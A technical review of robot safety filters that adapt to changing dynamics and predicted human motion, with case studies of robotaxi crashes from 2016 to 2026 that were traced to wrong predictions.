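The Robotarium at Georgia Tech lets people run experiments on its wheeled robots over the internet. Many users' programs don't avoid collisions, so a control barrier function filter adjusts their commands. Wheel slip and lost data packets still caused collisions, and an operator had to flag those experiments for a rerun. In *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* (2019), Emam, Glotfelter and Egerstedt added a fixed error bound of 5 rad/s to wheel speeds that can reach 25 rad/s. They had 22 robots repeatedly cross a circle at the same time. Robots were too close for a total of 138 seconds with the old filter and 0 seconds with the new one.

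Emam, Glotfelter and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation*, learned the disturbance bound from data. They modelled the disturbance as a change in how strongly the robot responds to commands, and used a Gaussian process to set the bound at two standard deviations either side of the estimated mean. The filter started with a wide bound and refitted it after every 50 new measurements, while the robots drove to wherever the uncertainty was greatest. In one quarter of the arena, they scaled all commands to 80 per cent. In the corners they plotted, the learned bounds included the true effect, and no robot broke the distance limit during the experiment.

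In a second test, seven robots crossed a circle for 30 minutes. They never broke the limit when using a bound learned beforehand, but without it they first broke the limit after five crossings, and more violations followed. They completed only 42 crossings with the bound, compared with 82 without it. Part of the difference came from three unusually slow crossings, probably caused by network delays.

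Despite the paper's title, neither test included drift. Emam and colleagues cite motor wear as motivation, but they assume that the disturbance depends only on the robot's state and leave changes over time to future work. The refits improved an estimate of how a fixed disturbance varies with state. Suppose instead that a motor wears until it delivers 80 per cent of the commanded speed, and that the data near some state contain 200 measurements from before the wear and 50 from after it. If all the measurements are weighted equally, the estimated loss of speed is 4 per cent, when the true loss is 20 per cent. The true value could easily lie outside the new bound.

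### When the change is faster than the update

Scheduled refitting suits gears that wear over months. The error bound has to cover the rate of drift multiplied by the time between refits. The hovering Crazyflies lost about 1.1 V in two minutes, which by the square rule is roughly 0.5 per cent of the thrust each second. Refitting every ten seconds would leave a thrust error of up to 5 per cent, and refitting every minute would leave about 25 per cent. If the drift speeds up, as it may near the end of a battery's charge, the filter keeps using the old bound until the next refit unless validation interrupts it.

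A robot that stores past models can adapt to a change within a few measurements if it has a model for the new condition and its recent motion identifies that condition. In *An Adaptive Framework for Reliable Trajectory Following in Changing-Contact Robot Manipulation Tasks* (2021), a robot arm slid from one surface to another with different friction. Its velocity spiked because the old model predicted the wrong force. The arm learned a new model, and recognised the first surface when it returned to it.

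When a robot meets an unfamiliar condition, the outcome depends on whether its method can reject every model in the bank. McKinnon and Schoellig's method can, and it then falls back on its cautious starting model. In *Tractable Stochastic Hybrid Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Processes for Repetitive Tasks*, D'Souza, Pant and Fischmeister (2025) simulate a vehicle that learns a terrain map and revises it as conditions change. They assume that the training data already include every terrain the vehicle meets, and their method scales the probabilities of the known terrains to add up to 1. Suppose an unknown surface has a likelihood of one in a million under one model and one in a hundred million under another. With equal prior probabilities and full weight on the likelihoods, the first model gets 99 per cent of the probability. The planner would then use a narrow error bound for the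 wrong surface.

Continual adaptation needs no list of conditions, but it lags. In the steering test, if each measurement were equally informative, the fast part alone would estimate after seven seconds that the robot still had 75 per cent of its turning response, when it had only 50. At 2 m/s the robot covers 14 m in that time. Newer models react faster. *ε-WM* (2026), which adapts on a fast and a slow timescale, was tested on a UR5e industrial arm whose joint friction fell abruptly by 62 per cent. Its forecast of the arm's position forty steps ahead was off by 6.5 cm on average, compared with 23.7 cm for an earlier adaptive model. Neither model could predict an impact that happened after the forecast began.

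A wider margin works immediately, without having to detect a change, but it reduces performance all the time, as the Robotarium's halved number of crossings suggests. When a change exceeds the margin, the harm depends partly on the backup. A Robotarium robot can always stop, and a zero command satisfies every constraint in the filter's model, but a drone with a weak battery has no equivalent backup.

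Some sudden changes are predictable because the robot causes them. Belkhale and colleagues' drone discarded its old data whenever it picked up or dropped a load. A filter could widen its margin at the same moment, before the motors take the weight, and narrow it again once new measurements match the model. This would not work for a flat tyre or a failing motor, which the robot cannot anticipate in the same way.

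## Robotaxi crashes traced to wrong predictions, 2016–2026

In the previous sections, robots met physical conditions that their models had not predicted. A robotaxi, or self-driving taxi, also has to predict what drivers, cyclists and pedestrians will do. Its software detects nearby road users, forecasts a path for each, and plans a route that avoids those paths. If a forecast is wrong, the software can choose a route that leads to a collision, and a safety filter that uses the same forecast will allow it.

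### What the companies report

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For a robotaxi fleet, the repair is usually a software update, which the company has often installed before filing. Waymo explains in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that its recall notice informed the public of an update it had begun to install two months earlier.

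The reports give dates, the number of vehicles and a short description of the wrong prediction. They rarely answer the three questions from the first section: whether the model was learned, whether a filter relied on it, and whether the system was operating outside its training data. In their recall reports on the crashes below, Cruise, Waymo and Zoox do not say whether the predictor was learned, what its training data lacked, or whether an independent system checked the planned route for collisions. In the form's space for the cause of the defect, Cruise and Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported".

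The later predictors were probably at least partly learned, since that is common in the industry, but the reports do not establish it. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which concerns cars that could lose track of a person lying beside them, mentions a "separate, parallel system" that detects impacts and so acts only after a collision.

### A bus that did not yield

On 14 February 2016, a Google self-driving Lexus hit a public bus in Mountain View, California. The car had moved to the right side of a wide lane to turn right, then stopped because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. To get past them, it had to move left into traffic passing it in the same lane.

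The Google self-driving car's software had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it, according to *Scenes from the streets* (2016), a monthly report by the Google project that later became Waymo. The bus kept going. Google's accident report gave speeds of 2 mph for the car and 15 mph (24 km/h) for the bus, according to Crowe's *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (2016).

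Neither the test driver nor any of the 16 people on the bus was hurt. *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* (Pritchard, 2016) puts the damage to the bus at $2,000 to $3,000. Google accepted part of the blame, which it had not done for any earlier crash. It simulated thousands of variations of the crash and changed the software to expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often. It did not say how many cars received the change.

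Several weeks before the crash, Google had taught its cars to hug the right-hand side of wide lanes before a turn, as human drivers do, so that other traffic could pass. A car that stays in the middle of the lane seldom has to merge with traffic in that lane. Engineers may therefore have had few examples of such merges when they built the predictor, whether they wrote its rules or trained it on data. Google does not discuss this possibility.

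The test driver was supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but had watched the bus in the mirror and, like the software, expected it to slow down or stop. Because the driver shared the software's assumption, this second check added little. Google mentions no automatic filter, so the case shows a wrong prediction but leaves the three questions open.

### A pedestrian with no predicted path

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had access to the car's recorded data, and its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is far more detailed than any of the recall reports.

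Uber's software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class, such as following the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It gave objects classified as "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. It also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their speed that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified this woman as one.

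| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
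| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

She was walking across the road the whole time, so a line through her successive positions would have pointed into the car's lane, but the software kept deleting those positions.

Uber's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator time to take over. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision entirely without decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 m/s² each second. It could not, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph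 (63 km/h).

A rough calculation separates the effects of the late prediction and the braking rules. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 m from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. Without the delay, but with the same limits, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Uber later let the deceleration build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. The police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in 21 m, so it could only just have stopped in time even if the brakes had responded instantly. If the software had made a correct forecast two seconds earlier, ordinary braking would have been enough.

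The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake, an independent safety filter that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The emergency brake avoided the collision in 17, mostly by slowing the car enough for her to get clear, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

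The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor oversight of operators. The wrong prediction was one of several failures, any of which could have been harmless without the others.

All of Uber's Volvo test cars, including the 40 based in Tempe, ran the same software. When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, its software kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had also removed the one-second delay and arranged for Volvo's emergency braking system to stay enabled. In a test described in NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the crash data through newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 88 m away and would have begun braking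 more than four seconds before the original impact.

This crash clearly answers the second question, because the software's emergency response depended on the predicted path and therefore started late. It is poor evidence about learned models, because the NTSB does not say which parts of the software were learned, and the goals for each class look like rules that engineers wrote. The situation was also familiar. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians. The software's design did not account for jaywalking, so more driving data alone would not have corrected the forecast.

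### Braking in the path of a speeding car

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The Cruise software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the road the Cruise car was entering. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The other car went straight and struck the Cruise car's right rear.

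Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) lists 80 vehicles with the affected software and gives no injury figure. After the crash, Cruise disabled such left turns across its fleet and reduced its operating area. On 6 July it released an update that improved the predictions, then gradually reintroduced the turns. Cruise determined that the updated software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision.

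Cruise points out that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. One incident is too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and it could plausibly be as high as one in 22,000. Cruise also cites the police report, which placed most of the fault on the other driver. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the company agreed to file the recall only after NHTSA suggested it, and did so "in deference to the agency's position".

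Of the robotaxi crashes in this section, this one comes closest to a documented filter failure. Cruise itself identifies a safety feature that intervened because of a wrong prediction, and the intervention left the car in another vehicle's path. Stopping is a safe backup manoeuvre only if the car can safely stay where it stops, which it cannot do in the middle of a junction.

Caution is still warranted because Cruise argues that the feature chose the option with the least potential for a serious collision, given the information available at the time, and published no data to test this claim. Cruise also does not say whether the predictor was learned, or whether the reflexive planner made its own predictions or used the main planner's.

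### A bus with a hidden front

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated San Francisco city bus, which had two sections joined by a flexible connection. The bus had pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, which at first detected both sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed down.

The software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car started braking too late. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) reports no other collisions from this fault and gives no injury figure. The recall covered 300 vehicles.

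A self-driving car has to predict the motion of objects it can't see, such as a cyclist who passes behind a van. In this crash, though, the rear section of the bus was still in view. Online validation, which compares predicted with observed motion, might have revealed the error once that section slowed. Cruise does not say whether the software made such a comparison or whether a simpler collision check was running alongside the planner.

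Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash. Its tests had evidently either not included this sequence of events or not caught the error. Cruise installed a correction in every vehicle two days after the crash. The report explains the wrong prediction fairly well, but it answers none of the three questions. Articulated buses are common in San Francisco, and Cruise describes only the combination of circumstances as rare.

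### Two collisions with the same pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards, straight along a shared center turn lane in Phoenix, Arizona. The pickup's rearmost axle was steered to one side, so the pickup travelled at an angle and stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind it in that lane and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

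Neither collision injured anyone, and neither Waymo car had passengers. Both happened at low relative speeds and caused minor damage. Waymo says in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software may have incorrectly predicted the motion of vehicles towed in this way. In its blog post, Waymo attributes the error to the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. A vehicle usually moves roughly in the direction it faces, and a towed one usually follows directly behind the vehicle pulling it. The pickup did neither, but Waymo does not say whether either expectation was built into its software.

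The second collision illustrates a risk that does not appear in single-robot experiments. All 444 recalled vehicles had the same weakness, so the next car to meet the pickup was likely to repeat the mistake. Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December and had updated the whole fleet by 12 January, which was fast for a software release, but a shared error can recur within minutes. Warning the other cars or routing them around the hazard would be faster, and Waymo does not say whether its staff tried either.

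This case bears mainly on the third question. Waymo calls such an encounter "exceptionally rare", and its cars had driven more than 10 million miles without a driver by the time of the recall. If the predictor was learned, its training data probably contained few or no similar examples. The strange arrangement was visible before contact, so a measure of distance from the training data might have given a warning in time to slow down. On the second question, Waymo does not say whether a separate filter was running, so we can't tell whether one failed or was absent.

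### Braking for collisions that were not coming

Two Zoox test vehicles with safety drivers were hit in April 2024 because of the opposite error. On 24 April in Las Vegas, one braked too hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle that was accelerating, apparently to overtake, ran into the back of it. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly behind the other vehicle and crossed from the vehicle's left to its right. Zoox writes in a chronology that the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked. The motorcycle then hit the vehicle from behind.

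NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. Its closing summary, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), found that hard braking by Zoox's software contributed to four collisions. Each involved a vulnerable road user, a term that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three people were injured. According to the recorded figures, this fault hurt more people than any of the missed collisions above, although only Uber's crash was fatal.

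The recall covered 258 vehicles. One trigger was a motorcycle or bicycle approaching rapidly. The other, according to Claims Journal (2025), was a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk just after the vehicle received a green light. Zoox put interim measures in place the day after each crash. It updated its test vehicles in July 2024 and finished updating its driverless vehicles by 7 November, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025). Zoox told the regulator that neither problem had recurred since April.

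Zoox initially argued that neither problem was a safety defect, because such situations were unlikely and the crashes were not severe. It filed the recall in March 2025 in light of NHTSA's position. The disagreement reflects how hard it is to judge false alarms. After a vehicle brakes for a predicted collision, engineers cannot observe what would have happened otherwise, so they have to reconstruct it. Many needless interventions leave no evidence except passenger discomfort.

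Uber meant its one-second delay to prevent this kind of braking. The two companies' crashes show why changing how readily such a filter brakes is not enough to make it safe. A filter that brakes only when a forecast is certain may brake too late, and one that brakes at every doubtful forecast endangers the traffic behind. Better predictions reduce both errors. A filter can also include the traffic behind in its check, so that it accounts for the risk of full braking.

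Zoox refers only to its driving software, which could mean the ordinary planner or a separate emergency layer, so the public documents do not show that a safety filter made the mistake. The company also does not say that the faulty prediction came from a learned model.

### An "inaccurately confident prediction"

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. No one was hurt. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the fault could occur when a robotaxi is travelling at more than 40 mph (64 km/h) and another car slowly pulls out of a driveway at right angles to the road, then stops. The robotaxi "may make an inaccurately confident prediction" that the car will continue into its lane. It plans its path around that prediction and can't respond in time when the car remains stopped.

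The word "confident" matters because a planner can handle an uncertain forecast by preparing for several outcomes. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 1 point to slowing down and 100 to a collision, and its preferred path leads to a collision if the other car stops. It should slow down whenever the chance of a stop is above 1 per cent. If the real chance is 20 per cent but the predictor estimates 0.5 per cent, the planner keeps its speed. These numbers are illustrative, and Zoox does not describe its planner or the manoeuvre the robotaxi chose.

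Zoox's chronology shows how the company narrowed down the problem:

| Date in 2025 | Action |
| --- | --- |
| 8 April | Crash; Zoox pauses all driverless operations |
| 10 April | Simulation and analysis tie the fault to speeds above 40 mph; driverless service resumes on slower routes |
| 11 April | Zoox confirms the root cause and begins testing a software update |
| 13 April | Zoox reports the crash to NHTSA |
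| 15 April | The update passes Zoox's safety clearance |
| 16–17 April | Zoox installs the update on all affected vehicles, and full operations resume |
| 1 May | Zoox files the recall, covering 270 vehicles |

The speed limit was a sensible temporary measure because it gave the cars more time to recover from a wrong forecast. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs about 23 m to stop from 40 mph and 29 m from 45 mph. Zoox's wording doesn't make clear whether the prediction was wrong only above 40 mph, or was also wrong at lower speeds but the robotaxi could still correct for it. In the second case, the slower routes would have hidden the error without fixing it.

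A car edging out of a driveway is common, unlike the angled pickup in Phoenix, so training data for city driving would normally include many examples, though perhaps fewer on fast roads. Zoox does not describe its training data, so the crash does not establish a distribution shift. Nor does it establish a filter failure, because if Zoox had an independent collision check, the company does not say whether the check shared the confident prediction, triggered too late or never triggered.

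### The 2026 recalls

None of the 2026 recalls examined here clearly belongs with these cases. *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026) covers 3,791 Waymo vehicles that might slow down and then enter standing water. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 robotaxis that might fail to detect heavy smoke. Neither fault involves predicting other road users.

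The closest candidate is a recall by Avride, which tests automated cars with human operators on board and offers rides in some of them through Uber. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026. Its *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) reports 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, with one alleged minor injury. Videos showed the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for stopped or slow-moving traffic, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

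Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) attributes the lane-change fault to situation-dependent constraints under which the software could make "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". The wording resembles Zoox's, but Avride applies "confidence" to the car's own manoeuvre. The software might have mispredicted the other vehicle's motion, failed to detect the vehicle, or detected it and left too little room. A wrong prediction is also unlikely to explain hitting a stationary object. The case therefore doesn't count as a prediction failure on the available record.

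Avride's repair is still relevant because it added something close to a safety filter. Updates between January and March 2026 restricted sideways manoeuvres and blocked lane changes when the software identified a potential conflict with other traffic. The block works only if the software recognises the conflict, and Avride does not say whether the new check uses the same detections and forecasts as the planner. The company finished installing the updates on 27 April and considers the fault resolved. The crashes that prompted the investigation were reported between December and April, before installation was complete, so they can't show how well the finished repair works. In July, Avride began adding a collision warning for the human operators, who had often had too little time to take over.

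## Filters that predict people: tests and repairs, 2018–2026

Laboratory studies describe the predictor in full, unlike the robotaxi recall reports. Since 2018, several research groups have given robots explicit models of human movement, tested them around people who did not fit those models, and tried to keep the robots safe despite the mismatch.

### From a forecast to a constraint

A filter for robots that operate near people computes the set of places where a person might be at each moment of the next few seconds. It enlarges that set to allow for the robot's size and tracking error, then rejects any action that would take the robot into it.

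The most cautious set contains every place the person could reach, but it grows quickly. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) considers a drone with a top speed of 0.25 m/s in a room 3.66 m square, with a person who walks at about 1 m/s. From the middle of the room, the person could reach any corner in 2.6 seconds, while the drone could fly only 65 cm in that time. After that, a filter that ruled out every place the person could reach would rule out the whole room.

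Predictors shrink the set by leaving out movements that a model rates as unlikely. Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues point out in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* that a person can always move in a way the model did not predict, and the robot may then follow a plan that only appears safe.

People also respond to the robot, so a better filter can change the behaviour it has to predict. Suppose a delivery robot stops whenever anyone comes within 3 m. Pedestrians learn to ignore it and walk in straight lines, so their recorded movements are very predictable. Engineers use the recordings to train a tighter predictor, and the robot now passes people at 1 m. The predictor was accurate for people near the robot that stopped at 3 m, but at 1 m some people sidestep, stop or hurry, which nobody did in the recordings.

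### Lowering trust when people act unexpectedly

Fisac and colleagues assume that people usually take the shortest way to a goal. Their model gives the probability of each possible next step u from position x as

P(u | x; β) = exp(β Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, u′)),

where Q is higher for steps on a shorter route and the sum covers all possible steps u′. Cognitive scientists use β to describe how rational a person is. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in the model. A large β puts nearly all the probability on the best step, and β = 0 makes every step equally likely. After each observed step, the robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

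new belief in β ∝ P(observed step | x; β) × old belief in β.

For example, suppose a person can step straight ahead, left or right, and each sidestep adds 0.3 m to the route. The probability of a left step is 4.5 per cent with β = 10 and 33 per cent with β = 0.05. If the robot initially assigns 90 per cent probability to β = 10 and the rest to β = 0.05, the 90 per cent falls to 55 per cent after one left step and 14 per cent after two. A robot that keeps β fixed at 10 would put the chance of two more left steps at 0.2 per cent, below the 1 per cent collision limit that Fisac and colleagues use. With the updated probabilities, the chance is about 9 per cent, so the robot has to give way.

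The experiment used 48 recorded walks by 16 people, replayed while a simulated drone crossed the same space. The drone used a fixed β of 10, a fixed β of 0.05, or the updated belief. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone did not know about, the version with β = 10 held its course and came dangerously close to them. The version with the updated belief almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than the other two. When people headed for a goal missing from the model, all three versions kept similar distances, but the one with the updated belief reached its goal several seconds sooner.

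The drone with β = 0.05 also came closer to people near the spill than the one with the updated belief, although low confidence should make a robot cautious. This is possibly because an uncertain forecast spreads probability thinly. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere in the room, the chance of finding them in a given 30 cm square would be only 0.7 per cent, which is below the limit before the filter adds its allowance for tracking error.

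The safety benefit appeared in one of the three settings, and Fisac and colleagues measured distances rather than counting collisions. The replayed walkers could not react to the drone, which matched the method's assumption that people never react. The experiment therefore left out the feedback in the delivery-robot example.

A predictor that updates its beliefs can still fail if the true explanation is not among those it considers. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) tested a robot whose model contained only two goals, with a person who walked straight between them. The Bayesian predictor gave too little probability to the space between the goals, and the robot's plan led to a collision. Their alternative uses probabilities only to discard very unlikely steps, then treats the rest as equally possible.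 This kept the robot clear of the person without blocking off everywhere the person could reach, and tests with a wheeled robot and a human participant supported the result.

Bansal and colleagues also calculated how long a robot must stay cautious around a predictable person. A robot that initially assigns a 90 per cent probability to the person moving at random takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to assign a 90 per cent probability to their walking straight. The slowest case is a person who keeps veering by about 15 degrees, because that movement fits both explanations fairly well.

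Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, extended the confidence method to two robots and two people. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) write in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* that robots in such demonstrations had to move slowly because the predictions took so long to compute. Their version runs on a graphics processor, updates 125 times a second and is 300 times faster than equivalent methods on an ordinary processor, which shortens the delay between a person's surprising step and the robot's new plan. They tested it on a real robot among several people.

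### The same rule for a neural predictor

Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, applied the idea to Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts how other cars will steer and accelerate. Trajectron++ outputs a bell curve for each control, and the filter divides the variance by β, which lies between a chosen minimum and 1. At β = 0.25, the range of controls the filter guards against is twice as wide as at β = 1. The filter then computes everywhere the other car could go using controls within that range.

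In a simulated junction, the other driver made a U-turn. A robot car that relied on the network detected this too late and crashed. With the confidence estimate, it detected a possible collision two seconds earlier and stopped before the stop line. The unsafe set came from a learned predictor, so this case nearly meets the three criteria from the first section, but one simulated encounter does not establish that the training data lacked U-turns. The minimum β caps how far the set can widen, so a driver who does something more extreme will still fall outside it.

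### Conformal prediction and its circular problem

Conformal prediction can turn a predictor's past errors into a safety distance without any theory of why people move as they do. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the standard recipe. Engineers record N walks that they did not use for training and note, for each, the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions. They sort these errors from smallest to largest. If the prediction may fail a fraction α of the time, the safety distance is the k-th smallest error, where

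k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Suppose nine walks have errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.9 m, and the allowed failure rate is 20 per cent. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the safety distance is the eighth-smallest error, 0.8 m. A tenth walk of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten, so there is an 80 per cent chance that it ranks in the lowest eight and its error is at most 0.8 m. The argument also works for a poor predictor, but the safety distance is larger.

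The method stops working if the tenth walk differs in kind from the first nine. Suppose the robot now drives closer to people and they swerve, which adds 0.3 m to every error. The errors then run from 0.4 to 1.2 m, and only five of the nine are within 0.8 m, so coverage falls from 80 per cent to about 56. Engineers can recalibrate and get a distance of 1.1 m. But people swerve less when the robot keeps 1.1 m away, so the new distance is wrong too. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

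Coverage can fall by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest change in the probability of any event and lies between 0 and 1. At a distance of 0.2, a 90 per cent guarantee still holds at least 70 per cent of the time. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a theorem of this type and notes that the cause of the shift is irrelevant. It also suggests comparing each new measurement with the old ones to detect a shift. The bound is hard to use for a safety filter because nobody knows the distance before the robot has operated under the new conditions.

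Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead limit how much the robot's plan changes between rounds of data collection. If people's paths change by at most a known amount for a given change of plan, then

new safety distance = distance measured under the old plan + largest change the new plan can cause.

The test used a simulated car and a pedestrian who moved away from it, a response that the predictor left out. The target coverage was 90 per cent, but with a fixed safety distance of about 0.54 m from a single calibration, coverage fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating every round without the extra allowance also brought coverage close to zero at first, though it recovered once the distance settled. The full method maintained the target coverage, and its safety distance settled at about 0.78 m. The low coverage did not necessarily mean collisions, because this pedestrian left the predicted area by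 stepping away from the car.

In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others. Its safety distance started at 8 m, and the measured requirement was 1.31 m. The method assumed a sensitivity of 0.6, meaning that a 1 m change in safety distance could change the requirement by up to 0.6 m, so it set the next distance to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 m. By the fifth update, the distance was about 1 m. No method in the comparison had a collision, probably because the other drones had trained among collision-avoiding neighbours and their behaviour hardly shifted. The proof that the distance settles requires a sensitivity below one third, so it doesn't cover this simulation, and the good result is only empirical. For real pedestrians, the sensitivity would have to be estimated from data.

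### Adaptive guarantees and filters that shift their own data

Adaptive conformal prediction updates the errors and the allowed failure rate while the robot operates. It typically widens the prediction set after a miss and narrows it after a success. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a 90 per cent target over 1,000 predictions permits 100 misses, all of which could occur in one crowded doorway. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) adds that the method needs a long warm-up among people before its guarantee is meaningful. The paper's alternative simulates how people would respond to each candidate plan, computes a safety distance from their simulated paths, and revises the plan. Its guarantee depends on how well the simulated people represent real ones.

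A filter can cause a similar shift without people. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) tested several learned filters on a controller that violated its constraints in 46 per cent of trials without a filter. Setting a filter to intervene earlier did not steadily reduce violations, as it should have. This may be because there were only 50 trials, or because the training data came from a filter with a different threshold, so earlier intervention led the backup controller into unfamiliar states. The paper therefore runs its conformal check on the system with the settings that will be used in deployment.

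### Barrier functions with a budget for shift

A belief control barrier function applies the barrier condition to a probability distribution over where another object might be, rather than to a single estimated position. In *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions*, Han, Vahs and Tumova (2025) represent the distribution by a few hundred samples and compute the margin to a collision for each one. They simulated an underwater robot that had to avoid a moving object without new sightings of it, as can happen when bubbles block the view. The table shows the results of 100 runs with 200 samples.

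| What the filter keeps safe | Reached the target | Collided | Timed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The average margin | 46 | 54 | 0 |
| At least 90 per cent of the distribution | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| The average of the worst 10 per cent | 91 | 0 | 9 |

The filter can also reserve part of its permitted risk for errors in the distribution itself. If it allows a 10 per cent chance of collision and reserves 9 percentage points for shift, the chance of collision under the distribution can be at most 1 per cent. With 500 samples, the formula then allows a collision in only 1 sample instead of 38.

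Han and colleagues tested this by making the object move 20 per cent faster than the robot's model assumed. The filter without a budget had 11 collisions in 100 runs and the one with a budget had 1, and neither timed out. The budget evidently helped, but they set its size to stay below the permitted risk, not by measuring the shift. It also formally covers only very small shifts. If the margin follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 cm, shifting the curve by 5 cm uses almost 10 percentage points of the budget.

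In *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) presented a later version that handles an unknown and changing number of objects, and they tested it on a real underwater robot.

### Guarding against everything or trusting the forecast

A car with a worst-case filter, which guards against every possible action by other drivers, can hardly merge in front of one because that driver might accelerate. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter that assumes the other driver will either take the lead or make room, and infers which from recent driving. The filter ignores actions that are very unlikely under this model. If the driver stops fitting either role, it gradually returns to guarding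 against every possible action. On recorded traffic, it was less restrictive than a conventional worst-case filter.

Like the Berkeley drone's retreat from the fan, this works only if the car still has a safe action left when the driver does something the model did not predict.

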